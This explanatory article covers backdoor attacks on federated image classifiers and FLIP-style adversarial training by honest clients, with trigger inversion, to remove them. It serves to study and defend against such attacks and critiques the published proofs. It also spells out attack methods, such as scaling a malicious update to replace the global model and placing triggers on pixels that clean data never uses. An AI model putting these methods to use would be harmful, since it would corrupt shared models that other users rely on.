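# Removing backdoors from a federated model through adversarial training by its clients

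## How backdoors enter a federated model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Phones, hospitals or companies (the *clients*) each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting weights to a central *server*, which combines them into a shared *global model*. Keyboard prediction on phones is the usual example, since few people would upload everything they type. The method took its present form when *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed a simple rule for averaging the clients' models. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the rule that practitioners use most.

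Keeping clients' data hidden from the server protects their privacy, but it also prevents the server from checking what they trained on. An attacker who controls one or more *malicious clients* can therefore train a *backdoor* into the model. This is hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer (the *target label*) whenever a certain pattern (the *trigger*) appears in the input. For example, a few altered pixels in the corner of a photograph might make the model classify any car as a bird. The model works as it should on photographs without the trigger, so its users have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

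Some defences rely on *honest clients*, the participants who follow the agreed training, to remove the backdoor. These clients train on inputs that imitate the trigger but carry their correct labels, to counteract the association that the attacker planted.

### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model. Each of them runs ordinary gradient descent on its own data, usually for several passes, and returns the result. The passes are there to save communication: McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones would upload at 1 MB/s or less, while computation on them costs almost nothing by comparison. The server then averages. In the notation of Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the step is

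$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right)$$

Here $G^t$ is the global model at round $t$ and $L_i^{t+1}$ is client $i$'s model after local training, so each bracket is one client's *update*. The federation has $n$ clients, of which $m$ take part in the round. The server's learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the global model moves. With $\eta = n/m$ the new global model is exactly the average of the $m$ local models, and with a smaller $\eta$ it goes only part of the way. The original rule of McMahan and colleagues also weights each client by its number of training examples. (Their pseudocode prints the sum over all clients, although only the selected ones have trained. A working version has to sum over the selected clients and divide by the examples those clients hold.)

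### Poisoned data and scaled updates

The simplest attack changes only the malicious client's data. The attacker stamps the trigger on some training images, changes their labels to the target label, and mixes them with untouched images so that the model learns to tell the two apart. Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered 5 images in each batch of 64. With too few untouched images, the model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds, whether or not they had the trigger.

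Averaging then dilutes the attacker's update. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the federation had 100 clients and $\eta$ was 1, so each update entered the global model with a weight of 1/100 and the honest updates swamped the attacker's. After plain poisoning with a pixel pattern, the model classified 10% of the triggered images as birds, which is the share of real birds in the set.

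Their remedy, from the attacker's point of view, is *model replacement*. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$, starting from $G^t$. The malicious client does not submit $X$ itself but an exaggerated version of it:

$$\tilde{L} = G^t + \gamma\,(X-G^t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}$$

In the averaging formula the server multiplies this update by $\eta/n$, which cancels $\gamma$ and leaves

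$$G^{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{honest}}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right) \approx X$$

The approximation holds when the honest updates roughly cancel out, as they do once the global model is close to convergence, so attackers prefer to wait until then. In the CIFAR-10 experiment the factor was 100. An attacker who does not know $n$ and $\eta$ can raise the factor each round and check how well the backdoor works. A factor that is too small still plants a partial backdoor.

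*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) prints the factor upside down, as $\eta/N$ instead of $N/\eta$. Its experiments still used the correct value, which is 100 when each round averages over ten clients and $\eta = 0.1$.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used one malicious client in one round to bring the backdoor to almost 100% accuracy, with no loss on the main task. When malicious clients could take part repeatedly, an attacker with 1% of the participants did as well through model replacement as one with 20% did through poisoned data alone. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) repeated the scaled attack on CIFAR-10 in their systematic review, *SoK*, and still measured success between 90% and 98% right after the last injection.

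Scaling is not necessary, however. In other runs by Lian and colleagues, four malicious clients out of a hundred sent unscaled updates over a longer stretch of training, and in 57 of 60 models the complete trigger then worked at least 80% of the time. Part of the difference from the 2018 result is probably that the server in these runs averaged the ten selected models directly, which gave each update a weight of 1/10. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) goes further and treats slow poisoning as a more realistic threat than model replacement. Access does not seem to explain why, since whoever controls the training software on a phone can multiply its weights as easily as relabel its photographs. But scaling does make the attack easier to detect, because a hundredfold update stands out when the server applies *robust aggregation*, meaning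 rules that discard or down-weight suspicious updates.

### Measuring the backdoor

Two numbers describe the state of a model under attack. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target label:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(x \oplus \text{trigger}) = y^{*} \,\middle|\, y \neq y^{*}\right]$$

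where $f$ is the global model, $y$ the true label and $y^{*}$ the target label. The condition on the right excludes test inputs that belong to the target class anyway. Xie and colleagues removed them, and Lian and colleagues build the exclusion into their definition. Without it, a perfectly healthy ten-class model would score about 10%, like the bird classifier above, and a defence that reached 10% would look as if it had left something behind.

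High accuracy on ordinary inputs does not rule out a backdoor. In *FLIP*, the best-documented defence based on adversarial training by clients, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022) attacked an undefended model for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) in every training round. The model classified 98.7% of ordinary digits correctly, but it gave the attacker's chosen label 100% of the time when the trigger was present.

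### Single-shot and continuous attacks

In a *single-shot attack*, one or more malicious clients each take part in only one round, usually sending a scaled update. In a *continuous attack*, malicious clients take part in every round. Experimenters tend to start both attacks after the model has converged, because poisoning from the first round can keep the model from ever becoming accurate, and a backdoor in an inaccurate model is of little use to an attacker.

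After a single-shot attack, honest updates gradually weaken the backdoor, and experiments measure how fast. In the MNIST experiment of Xie and colleagues, the success rate of a single attacker using the full trigger had fallen to 21% after 50 rounds, although other attackers design their backdoors to last much longer. In a continuous attack, malicious updates keep renewing the backdoor while the defence tries to remove it. Lian and colleagues call the backdoor's success *exposure* while malicious updates are still arriving, and *persistence* only after the last of them.

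Zhang and colleagues drew ten of 100 clients per round and made four of the ten malicious, in every round when the attack was continuous. This test is harsh and artificial, because a server that cannot tell malicious clients from honest ones draws both at random. If four of the 100 clients were malicious, it would draw an average of 0.4 of them per round. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) rejects fixed quotas of attackers for that reason. It reports that the distributed attack of Xie and colleagues, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, failed on one image dataset under random selection even with no defence in place. Defences that survive the quota may still fail in practice, since experiments with the benchmark suite *BackFed* (2025) exposed failures in leading defences when client participation was realistic.

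### Uneven data

Clients hold data from different populations. For example, one phone might hold mostly photographs of dogs and another mostly photographs of food. Most papers call such data non-i.i.d. (not independent and identically distributed). Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish between differences in labels, features and quantity.

Experimenters usually simulate the differences in labels between clients. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much the mixes vary. With a very large $\alpha$, every client has the same mix as the whole population, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client holds a single class. In the most skewed settings, plain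 federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.0% for training on pooled data.

Studies of backdoors mostly sit in the middle of this range. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9, while Zhang and colleagues and Lian and colleagues used 0.5. (Zhang and colleagues describe their 0.5 as the setting of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which it is not, so a comparison of the two sets of figures needs some care.)

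Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues argue that uneven data helps attackers, who can exploit skewed updates. This is plausible for concealment, because a malicious update is harder to spot when honest updates differ widely. But uneven data does not necessarily make the backdoor itself take hold more easily. In a single-shot attack on an undefended MNIST model, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 76% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 93% at $\alpha = 2.0$, where the data was more even. Uneven data also affects defences that rely on honest clients, since a client with no pictures of cats cannot train the model to resist a trigger that works on cats.

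### Who knows what

In the usual threat model, the attacker has complete control over the malicious clients, including their data, their training procedure and the weights they submit, and can change these from round to round. The attacker does not control the server's averaging or the honest clients.

The server holds no client data, and in the setting of Zhang and colleagues it does not know which clients to trust. It may not have access to individual updates either. *Secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol, reveals only the combined result, so most forms of robust aggregation have no individual updates to inspect. Honest clients do not know the trigger. They must work out what to train against from their own data and the backdoored global model that the server sends them.

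Zhang and colleagues also restrict the trigger to a fixed patch, the same pattern on every image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already planted backdoors that respond to natural features, such as green paint on a car, and require no alteration of the image. A defence that looks for small patches would not obviously work against these.

### Two meanings of adversarial training

The defence goes by the name of *adversarial training*, and the literature uses that name for two different procedures. In the older sense it protects a model against *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone alters slightly at prediction time in order to mislead it. The model trains on the worst small change to each input:

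$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(w;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $\ell$ for the loss, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. Nothing here presupposes a malicious client. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) studies this procedure in a federation and shows that a malicious client can undo it: by model replacement a single attacker swapped in a model without the hardening, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed high. (The attacker needed such a model in the first place, which the paper itself calls an unreasonable assumption before it turns to ways of extracting one.)

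In the newer sense, clients train on *reconstructed triggers*. A client searches for a small pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to overwrite, such that the pattern pushes many different images to one label. It then trains on

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta$$

with the true label of $x$. FLIP works this way. *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also uses adversarial techniques to optimise candidate triggers, with which clients then patch the model, and reports success rates below 3% for three attacks, model replacement among them.

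A small-perturbation method tailors a faint change to each image, whereas a trigger is one pattern used for all images and can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, provided it is small. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that adversarial examples exploit the existing boundaries between classes, while a backdoor moves them. Confusingly, their paper also uses "adversarial training" for what the *attacker* does.

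### Three meanings of recovery

"Recovery" is equally ambiguous. Most often it means that the attack success rate has fallen, but it can also mean that clean accuracy has returned to its former level. Since a good backdoor doesn't reduce clean accuracy, any loss to recover is mainly caused by the defence. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result under continuous attack, the model recovered only in the first sense. Attack success fell from 85% to 23%, with the help of a filter that rejects low-confidence answers, but clean accuracy also fell, from 78% to 71%.

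In the strictest sense, removing a backdoor means producing a model equivalent to one that no malicious client ever touched. Retraining from scratch without those clients would achieve this, but it would mean repeating all the training and knowing which clients were malicious. FedRecover, which Lian and colleagues list among the repair methods, instead uses updates that the server has stored. Adversarial training by clients does not try to produce an equivalent model, since it continues training from the poisoned weights.

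A low attack success rate also cannot prove equivalence. Lian and colleagues examined models whose attackers had each trained on one piece of a trigger, and found that the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the whole trigger. A test using only the complete trigger would not show whether a repair had left such a piece active.

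## Why training by honest clients can weaken a backdoor

Honest clients train the global model in every round, yet a backdoor can survive all of that training. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier. This model multiplies an image, treated as a row of pixel values $x$, by a table of weights $W$ with one column per class. The result is a score for each class, and the *softmax* function converts the scores into probabilities $p$ that add up to one. Let $Y$ be the correct label, as a row with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. The usual loss, *cross-entropy*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Its gradient for one image is

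$$\nabla_W\,\ell = x^{T}(p-Y)$$

Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from $W$. For the weight that connects pixel $v$ to class $i$, the gradient is $x_v(p_i-Y_i)$, the pixel's value times the error in the predicted probability. If the pixel is zero, its weights do not change, however wrong the prediction is.

### Pixels that clean data never uses

MNIST images have blank margins, so an attacker can build a trigger from pixels that are zero in every clean image. Training on poisoned images gives those pixels large weights towards the target label. Honest clients that train only on clean images compute a gradient of exactly zero for these weights in every round, so the backdoor stays.

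Honest clients would see no sign of the backdoor in their own data either. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that if the trigger lies in a direction that clean data never uses, the poison does not change the optimal linear classifier's predictions on clean inputs. A single poisoned example can be enough. Only the penalty on large weights resists the backdoor in such a direction, and the attack succeeds once the length of the poisoned example exceeds $1/\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is the importance of the training data relative to the penalty. The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum (2021) showed in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that a random direction probably works if the model has many more input dimensions than the data occupies.

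The penalty also shrinks every weight a little at each step, including weights the data doesn't use, which would otherwise have zero gradient. But this is slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.0005, both ordinary for image classifiers, each step removes 0.005% of a weight, so halving it takes about 14,000 steps.

Photographs seldom have pixels that are always black, so clean training on them does affect the trigger's weights. The effect is small if clean images hardly vary in the trigger's direction. Consistent with this, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that for linear models with squared loss, the most damaging trigger direction is the one in which clean data varies least.

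### Supplying the missing gradient

An honest client can create the missing gradient by stamping a pattern like the trigger on its own images and keeping their correct labels. The trigger pixels are then nonzero, and the backdoor makes the error $p-Y$ large.

Suppose the trigger is one pixel with the value 1, and the attacker wants the label "2". On a clean image of a 7, the model's score is 4 for "7" and 0 for "2", ignoring the other classes. The attacker has raised the trigger pixel's weight for "2" to 9, so adding the trigger raises the score for "2" from 0 to 9 and gives that label a probability of 99.3%.

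An honest client now stamps the pixel on a 7 and trains with the label "7". The gradient is 0.993 for the pixel's weight towards "2" and −0.993 for its weight towards "7". At a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers the weight towards "2" by about 0.1 and raises the weight towards "7" by the same amount, so the gap between the two scores shrinks from 5 to 4.8. After about 30 steps the two scores are roughly equal. This calculation counts only the trigger pixel, and fewer steps are needed in practice because the weights for the strokes of the 7 also adjust. Over many images the true labels differ, so the increases spread across the other classes while all the decreases fall on the target label.

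The stamped pattern does not have to match the trigger exactly. If the real trigger is $\delta$ and the client stamps $\delta'$, one training step changes the target label's score on a triggered image, through the trigger's own weights, in proportion to the dot product $\langle\delta,\delta'\rangle$. A pattern that covers half of the trigger's pixels at full strength therefore produces half the change that an exact match would, and one that shares no pixels with the trigger produces none. This is consistent with a result on a deep network, where Zhang and colleagues had clients stamp random patterns on CIFAR-10 images and the attack success rate stayed at about 81%, no better than without a defence.

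A client that searches the backdoored model for an effective pattern has a fair chance of finding one that overlaps with the trigger. In a linear model, the image change that raises the target label's score most for its size follows the largest weights, which are the ones the attacker inflated. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves for logistic regression, a linear model, that adversarial perturbations of the backdoored model point largely along the trigger. The proof assumes that clean images occupy only part of the input space, and it makes further assumptions about margins and the size of the perturbation.

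### Six honest clients against four malicious ones

In a federation the malicious clients push back. The following illustration is a deliberate simplification and not a model of any experiment. Ten clients take part in a round, and the server averages their updates. Six honest clients each lower the trigger weight by $h$, and four malicious clients each raise it by $a$. The average change is

$$\frac{4a-6h}{10}$$

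and the weight falls only if $h > \tfrac{2}{3}a$. Honest clients that train on clean images alone have $h=0$, so any malicious push at all makes the backdoor grow.

Whether the weight falls over time depends heavily on the quota of four attackers per round. Under random selection, a round has an average of 0.4 malicious clients and 9.6 honest ones, so the weight falls if $h$ exceeds $a/24$.

In practice $h$ and $a$ change as the backdoor weakens. By the gradient formula, an honest client's push is proportional to the probability $p$ that the model gives the target label on a stamped image. A malicious client trains on similar images with the target label, so its push is proportional to $1-p$. If both sides train alike in every other respect, the weight settles where

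$$6p = 4(1-p)$$

which gives $p=0.4$. The true label then has the other 60%, and the attack fails on a typical image although the malicious clients never stop. With equal pushes, the target label's probability simply settles at the malicious share of the clients.

Attackers can upset this balance by scaling their updates. If each malicious client multiplies its update by $\gamma$, the weight falls only if $h > \tfrac{2}{3}\gamma a$, and the balance moves to

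$$p = \frac{4\gamma}{4\gamma+6}$$

A factor of 1.5 is enough to bring the target label level with the true one, and a factor of 10 brings it to 87%. Honest clients can respond by raising their learning rate or stamping more images, but only until clean accuracy suffers. The attacker can choose $\gamma$ freely unless the server limits the size of updates.

A single-shot attack is easier to undo because $a$ is zero after the one scaled update, so no further push from the attacker offsets the honest ones. Clients that stamp a good imitation of the trigger on their training images will therefore eventually weaken the backdoor. Without stamping, their training would not weaken a backdoor whose trigger is on unused pixels.

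Honest clients had a stronger influence in Zhang and colleagues' experiments than in this illustration. They trained at a learning rate of 0.1, while malicious clients trained at 0.05. Each honest batch had 64 stamped images, while a malicious batch of 64 had 20 poisoned images on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. However, FLIP spreads its stamped images over many pairs of labels, and only some of those pairs involve the attacker's target.

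### FLIP's bounds on the change in loss

Zhang and colleagues tried to turn the gradient argument into a guarantee. Their analysis compares the global model after one round with the defence and after one round without it. Let $\delta$ be the real trigger and $\delta+\epsilon$ the reconstructed one, so that $\epsilon$ is the error of the reconstruction. The honest client trains on its clean images $x_j$ and on stamped copies $z_j = x_j+\delta+\epsilon$. Everything else in the round is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves a difference in weights of

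$$\Delta W = \eta\sum_j z_j^{T}\left(Y_j-p(z_j)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Their first theorem bounds what this difference does to the loss on any input $x$ with label $c$:

$$\min_t\,(x\Delta W)_t-(x\Delta W)_c \;\le\; \mathcal{L}'-\mathcal{L} \;\le\; \max_t\,(x\Delta W)_t-(x\Delta W)_c$$

Here $\mathcal{L}'$ is the loss with the defence, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss without it, and $(x\Delta W)_t$ the change in the score of class $t$. The proof uses the fact that cross-entropy is the logarithm of the sum of all exponentiated scores, minus the score of the labelled class. The change in this logarithm must lie between the smallest and largest score changes.

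The argument makes sense only if $c$ is the attacker's target label on triggered inputs, because the defence should make the model worse at predicting that label. A useful guarantee would show that the loss on triggered inputs, measured against the target label, goes up while the loss on clean inputs hardly changes.

The second theorem states how accurate the reconstructed trigger must be. In a more compact notation than the original, let $A=\Delta W/\eta$, with columns $A_t$, let $y^{*}$ be the target label, and let $t_s$ be the class whose score falls most on the triggered image $x_s+\delta$. The theorem allows an error of at most $\alpha$ in any pixel, where

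$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_s\left[(z_sA)_{t_s}-(z_sA)_{y^{*}}\right]}{\left\|\sum_s\left(A_{t_s}-A_{y^{*}}\right)\right\|_1}$$

If no entry of $\epsilon$ exceeds $\alpha$, then according to the theorem, the lower bound on the change in loss, summed over the triggered images, is at least zero.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks because its lower bound can never be positive. The bound is the smallest change in any class's score minus the change in the target label's score, and the target label is itself one of the classes. The condition "at least zero" therefore holds only when the bound equals zero, which requires the target label's score to fall at least as much as every other score on every triggered image.

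The formula for $\alpha$ also depends on $z_s$ and $A$, which the proof treats as fixed even though both contain the error $\epsilon$ that the formula is supposed to limit. When the reconstruction is perfect, every term in the numerator is zero or negative, so the formula allows no error. A client also could not check the condition without knowing the real trigger.

For clean inputs, the theorem bounds the increase in loss by the upper bound from the first theorem, written out. It gives no numerical value for this bound and no reason to expect it to be small, so only experiments support the claim that accuracy stays similar.

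Part of the argument still holds if the stamped images fool the model almost completely, none of them belongs to the target class, and each overlaps with the triggered images. The gradient formula then implies that one small training step lowers the target label's score more than any other label's, and the first theorem's proof shows that the loss on triggered images rises. The algebra supports little beyond that single step.

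### A higher loss and the same label

Even if the loss were certain to rise, the attack success rate might not fall. In the example with the 7, ten steps of training on the stamped image reduce the probability of "2" from 99.3% to about 95%. The loss against the target label rises from 0.007 to about 0.05, but the model still outputs "2". The attack success rate depends only on the predicted label, so it stays the same until another class becomes more probable than the target.

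Zhang and colleagues try to close this gap with a corollary that uses a *confidence threshold* $\tau$, a predicted probability below which the deployed model gives no answer. They count the triggered inputs whose loss against the target label exceeds $-\log\tau$, with and without the defence. Above that loss, the target label has a probability below $\tau$, so the attack fails because the model either predicts another label or gives no answer. For $\tau=0.3$, the loss has to exceed 1.2, about 180 times its starting value in the example.

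The corollary adds the theorems' lower bound to the original loss and counts how many more inputs cross the rejection threshold. Under the corollary's condition, that bound is zero, so it guarantees no additional rejections. Many more inputs may be rejected in practice, but the theorem does not establish this.

Manoj and Blum have a firmer result on adversarial training, but in a different setting. They show that, under certain assumptions, it can detect backdoored examples in a training set if there are enough of them, and can recover a robust classifier when it does not detect them. They prove that if the trigger is no larger than the gap between the classes, no linear classifier can keep the full gap and also fit a sufficiently contaminated training set. The errors that remain reveal the contamination. This requires the learner to hold the contaminated data, whereas in a federation the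 honest clients hold only clean data and the server holds no data.

### What the assumptions leave out

FLIP's analysis assumes one honest client, one malicious client and a single local training step. It also sets each client's weight in the average to 1, although the weights should add up to 1. This doubles the calculated effect of the defence but doesn't change its direction.

Assuming that the malicious update cancels is a more serious problem. The assumption is reasonable within one round, because the malicious client starts from the same global model in both cases. From the next round on, it starts from a model that the honest client has already trained against the trigger. Its poisoned images now have a higher loss and produce larger gradients, as in the balance between $p$ and $1-p$ above. An attacker who knows about the defence can also choose a different update from the start. The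 analysis therefore covers only the first round of a continuous attack and cannot establish the eventual outcome.

When clients take many local steps between one average and the next, a single gradient no longer determines the result. Clients in the main FLIP experiments took many such steps, training for five or ten passes over their data.

The argument for one linear layer applies only partly to deep networks. The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier with internal features in place of pixels, so the same gradient formula applies to it. But the features also change during training. In a convolutional network, the same small filter passes over the whole image, so clean pixels in the middle alter weights that also process a trigger in the corner. This may be one reason some backdoors in deep networks fade under clean training, although by the linear argument they should stay.

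*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the backdoor in a deep network as a direction in feature space. It calculates this direction as the difference between the average features of correctly classified images at one layer before and after adding the trigger. If other patterns can shift the features in that direction, training against one reconstructed trigger may not remove the backdoor, even if it makes the trigger's pixels harmless.

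### The test on logistic regression

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that follows their theoretical setting, with logistic regression on MNIST, one server, one honest client and one malicious client. They trained the model until it converged and then started the attack.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, FLIP | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
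| Single-shot | 88.43% | 84.58% | 64.48% | 5.28% |
| Continuous | 83.03% | 80.76% | 63.78% | 4.90% |

The single-shot row tests the training itself more cleanly, because FLIP applies its confidence threshold only under continuous attack. The fall from 64% without the defense to 5% with it is large, though the training also lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points. Zhang and colleagues generally took measurements at least 60 rounds after the attack. If they did so here, clean training had not removed the backdoor from the undefended model by then, as we would expect from the zero-gradient argument about unused pixels.

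In the continuous row, half of the clients were malicious in every round. If the honest and malicious clients had influenced the model equally, the target label would have been left at about 50%. The honest client must therefore have had more influence, or the threshold must have rejected many of the remaining cases. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

The experiment supports the general mechanism more than the theorems. The paper reports neither the error of the reconstructed trigger nor the change in loss, so the results cannot show whether the condition on $\alpha$ held. The sample counts it gives as a check on the corollary restate the attack success rates and clean accuracies, although it describes them as counts of rejected inputs. For triggered images, the count is 5,816 of 9,020 (64.48%) without the defence and 476 (5.28%) with it, and these percentages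 are the attack success rates.

### Where removal stops working

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader theory of backdoors in federated learning. It classifies attacks by *deviation*, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Robust aggregation and outlier detection work against large deviations, which are easy to detect or exceed a limit. Removal methods, which modify the model after aggregation, work against small deviations, but above some deviation they would have to change the model so much that they ruined its accuracy on clean inputs.

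This limits the case for adversarial training by clients more than it confirms it. In their theory, "removal" means that the server fine-tunes the global model on its own small, clean dataset. They neither cite nor test FLIP, in which the server has no data and the clients do the adversarial training. Still, the limit on scaled updates matches the one in the illustration, where honest clients with a bounded push cannot offset a large enough $\gamma$.

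Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this for fine-tuning. With 20 clients, fine-tuning removed an ordinary backdoor that one malicious client had inserted. When that client scaled its updates, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 87%, and clean accuracy was still 79%.

The other half of the theory, that every removal method eliminates every backdoor below some deviation, is less secure. Fenaux and colleagues argue for it only informally, and the linear classifier is a counterexample. If the trigger uses pixels that are blank in clean data and large weights aren't penalized, fine-tuning on clean images never reduces the trigger's weights. An attacker can then add a tiny amount to them in each round until the backdoor works. Images stamped with a good reconstruction of the trigger would supply a gradient that reduces those weights, so clients that train on them may do better in this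 case than the theory's own removal method. No experiment in *Hammer and Anvil* tests this.

Their remedy is to combine the two kinds of defence, so that a limit on large deviations keeps the attack within reach of removal. They conjecture that some pair leaves no gap for the attacker. Three of their six combinations held on CIFAR-10 against eight malicious clients out of 20 who knew the defence and all the honest updates, with attack success between 14% and 36%. (They treat anything below 50% as a successful defence, which is generous.)

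For FLIP, the natural counterpart would be a cap on $\gamma$. Norm bounding, which shrinks any update above a set length, is convenient because clients can prove that they respect the limit without revealing their updates, so it can work alongside secure aggregation. But norm bounding with server fine-tuning was one of the three combinations that failed. When four of the 20 clients were malicious, the attack succeeded 68% of the time.

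## Reconstructing the trigger from a client's own data

Honest clients need a pattern that overlaps with a trigger they have never seen. In *trigger inversion*, a client searches for a small pattern that makes the backdoored model assign a chosen label to the client's ordinary images. If that label is the attacker's target, the real trigger should be one of the easiest patterns to find.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for models trained in one place. Its example was a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates in a picture containing a particular symbol. Neural Cleanse computes a trigger for each class. If one is abnormally small, it treats that class as the attacker's target, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) explains. The model's owner then retrains the model on images that carry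 the reconstructed trigger but keep their true labels, as FLIP's clients do.

### The search, step by step

During the search, the client keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only the pattern. For a given target label $t$, it proceeds as follows:

1. It fills a mask $m$ and a pattern $\delta$ with random values. The mask has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern has a colour for each pixel.
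2. It stamps them on a batch of images from other classes: $x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta$.
3. It runs the model $f$ on the stamped images and computes the loss

$$\ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

4. It changes $m$ and $\delta$ slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and keeps a small mask that still sends most of the images to $t$.

The first term of the loss is small when the model assigns the stamped images to label $t$. The second term adds up the entries of the mask, so $\lambda$ is the price of covering a pixel. Without this penalty, the search could simply paint a complete bird over every photograph. (FLIP's printed pseudocode leaves out step 4, so anyone who reimplements it from the paper has to add the update.)

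The gradients show how the penalty works. If $g$ is the gradient of the first term with respect to the stamped image, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}}{\partial \delta} = m\cdot g, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}}{\partial m} = (\delta-x)\cdot g + \lambda$$

A mask entry grows only where replacing the pixel lowers the first term by more than $\lambda$ per unit of mask. The client averages the first term over the batch, so replacing a pixel has little net effect if it lowers the term on some images and raises it on others. This favours patterns that work on every image, as a trigger does.

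The linear classifier from the earlier example gives a clean 7 a score of 4 for "7" and 0 for "2", and its trigger pixel has a weight of 9 towards "2". Stamping that pixel with mask value $m$ raises the score for "2" to $9m$, so the label flips once $m$ exceeds 0.44. If any other pixel can close the gap by at most 0.5, flipping the label without the trigger pixel would take more than eight pixels, so the penalty steers the search towards the trigger.

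The value of $\lambda$ also affects how strong the reconstructed trigger is. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the mask in this example reaches 1 and the client recovers the trigger at full strength. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest at a mask value of about 0.68. The client would then train on a fainter copy of the trigger, and each training step would reduce the backdoor by roughly two thirds as much as with the full-strength trigger.

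### Class distance

The size of the mask that takes images of class $s$ to label $t$ is known as the *class distance*:

$$d_{s\to t} = \|m_{s\to t}\|_1$$

If every mask entry is 0 or 1, this is the number of pixels that have to change. In the example, the backdoor cuts the distance from "7" to "2" from more than 8 to about 0.44.

FLIP takes the measure from *Model Orthogonalization*, where Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) use it to describe how hard it is to flip all or most images of one class to another. The measure goes back to the mask sizes in Neural Cleanse, which their search code is also based on. They found that class distances in many ordinary pre-trained models are very small and do not match human intuition. For example, turtles may be closer to birds than cats are to dogs.

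A short distance therefore does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse compares the classes with one another and flags any whose anomaly score is above 2, but in the federated experiments of *Sniper Backdoor* (2022), it did not flag the attacker's target class in any attack setting.

FLIP does not need this comparison because its clients never decide which label the attacker chose. They train against triggers for many pairs of labels, which should lengthen the distances in general. Tao and colleagues call this *hardening*.

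### Choosing which label pairs to search

With $n$ classes there are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of source and target, because the trigger that makes the model misclassify dogs as birds differs from the one for birds as dogs. Ten classes give 90 pairs and 100 classes give 9,900. Each pair needs its own search with many gradient steps, so no phone could search all of them in every round.

FLIP reduces the number of searches with a warm-up. The first time the server selects a client, the client searches for one *universal trigger* per label, a pattern that sends images of all other classes to that label. During each search, the client records how the loss changes for each source class and uses this to estimate the distances. It stores the estimates in a table and searches for a separate trigger for each of the most promising pairs. In later rounds, it starts from the table and updates the entries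 for the pairs it works on, which leaves more time for training.

Whether FLIP selects the right pairs is less clear. It prioritizes pairs with large distances, on the grounds that hardening can improve them most. But a backdoor shortens the distances to the attacker's target, so ranking pairs by mask size would put those that most need repair last.

Zhang and colleagues describe the ranking in two ways. Their pseudocode stores mask sizes, but their text describes ranking pairs by how much the loss varies during the search. A backdoored pair could rank high on the second measure because the loss starts high and drops sharply once the search finds the trigger. FLIP's results suggest that clients trained against the attacker's target often enough for the defense to work, but no experiment in the paper tests the selection rule on its own.

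A stored table can also go out of date. If a client did its warm-up before the attack began, its table describes a model without the backdoor, and the client may keep working on pairs unrelated to the backdoor.

*Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* limits the search differently. For each source class $s$, the client picks the single target $t'$ with the lowest combined loss:

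$$t' = \arg\min_{t'\neq s}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(s\to t') + \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(s)\right]$$

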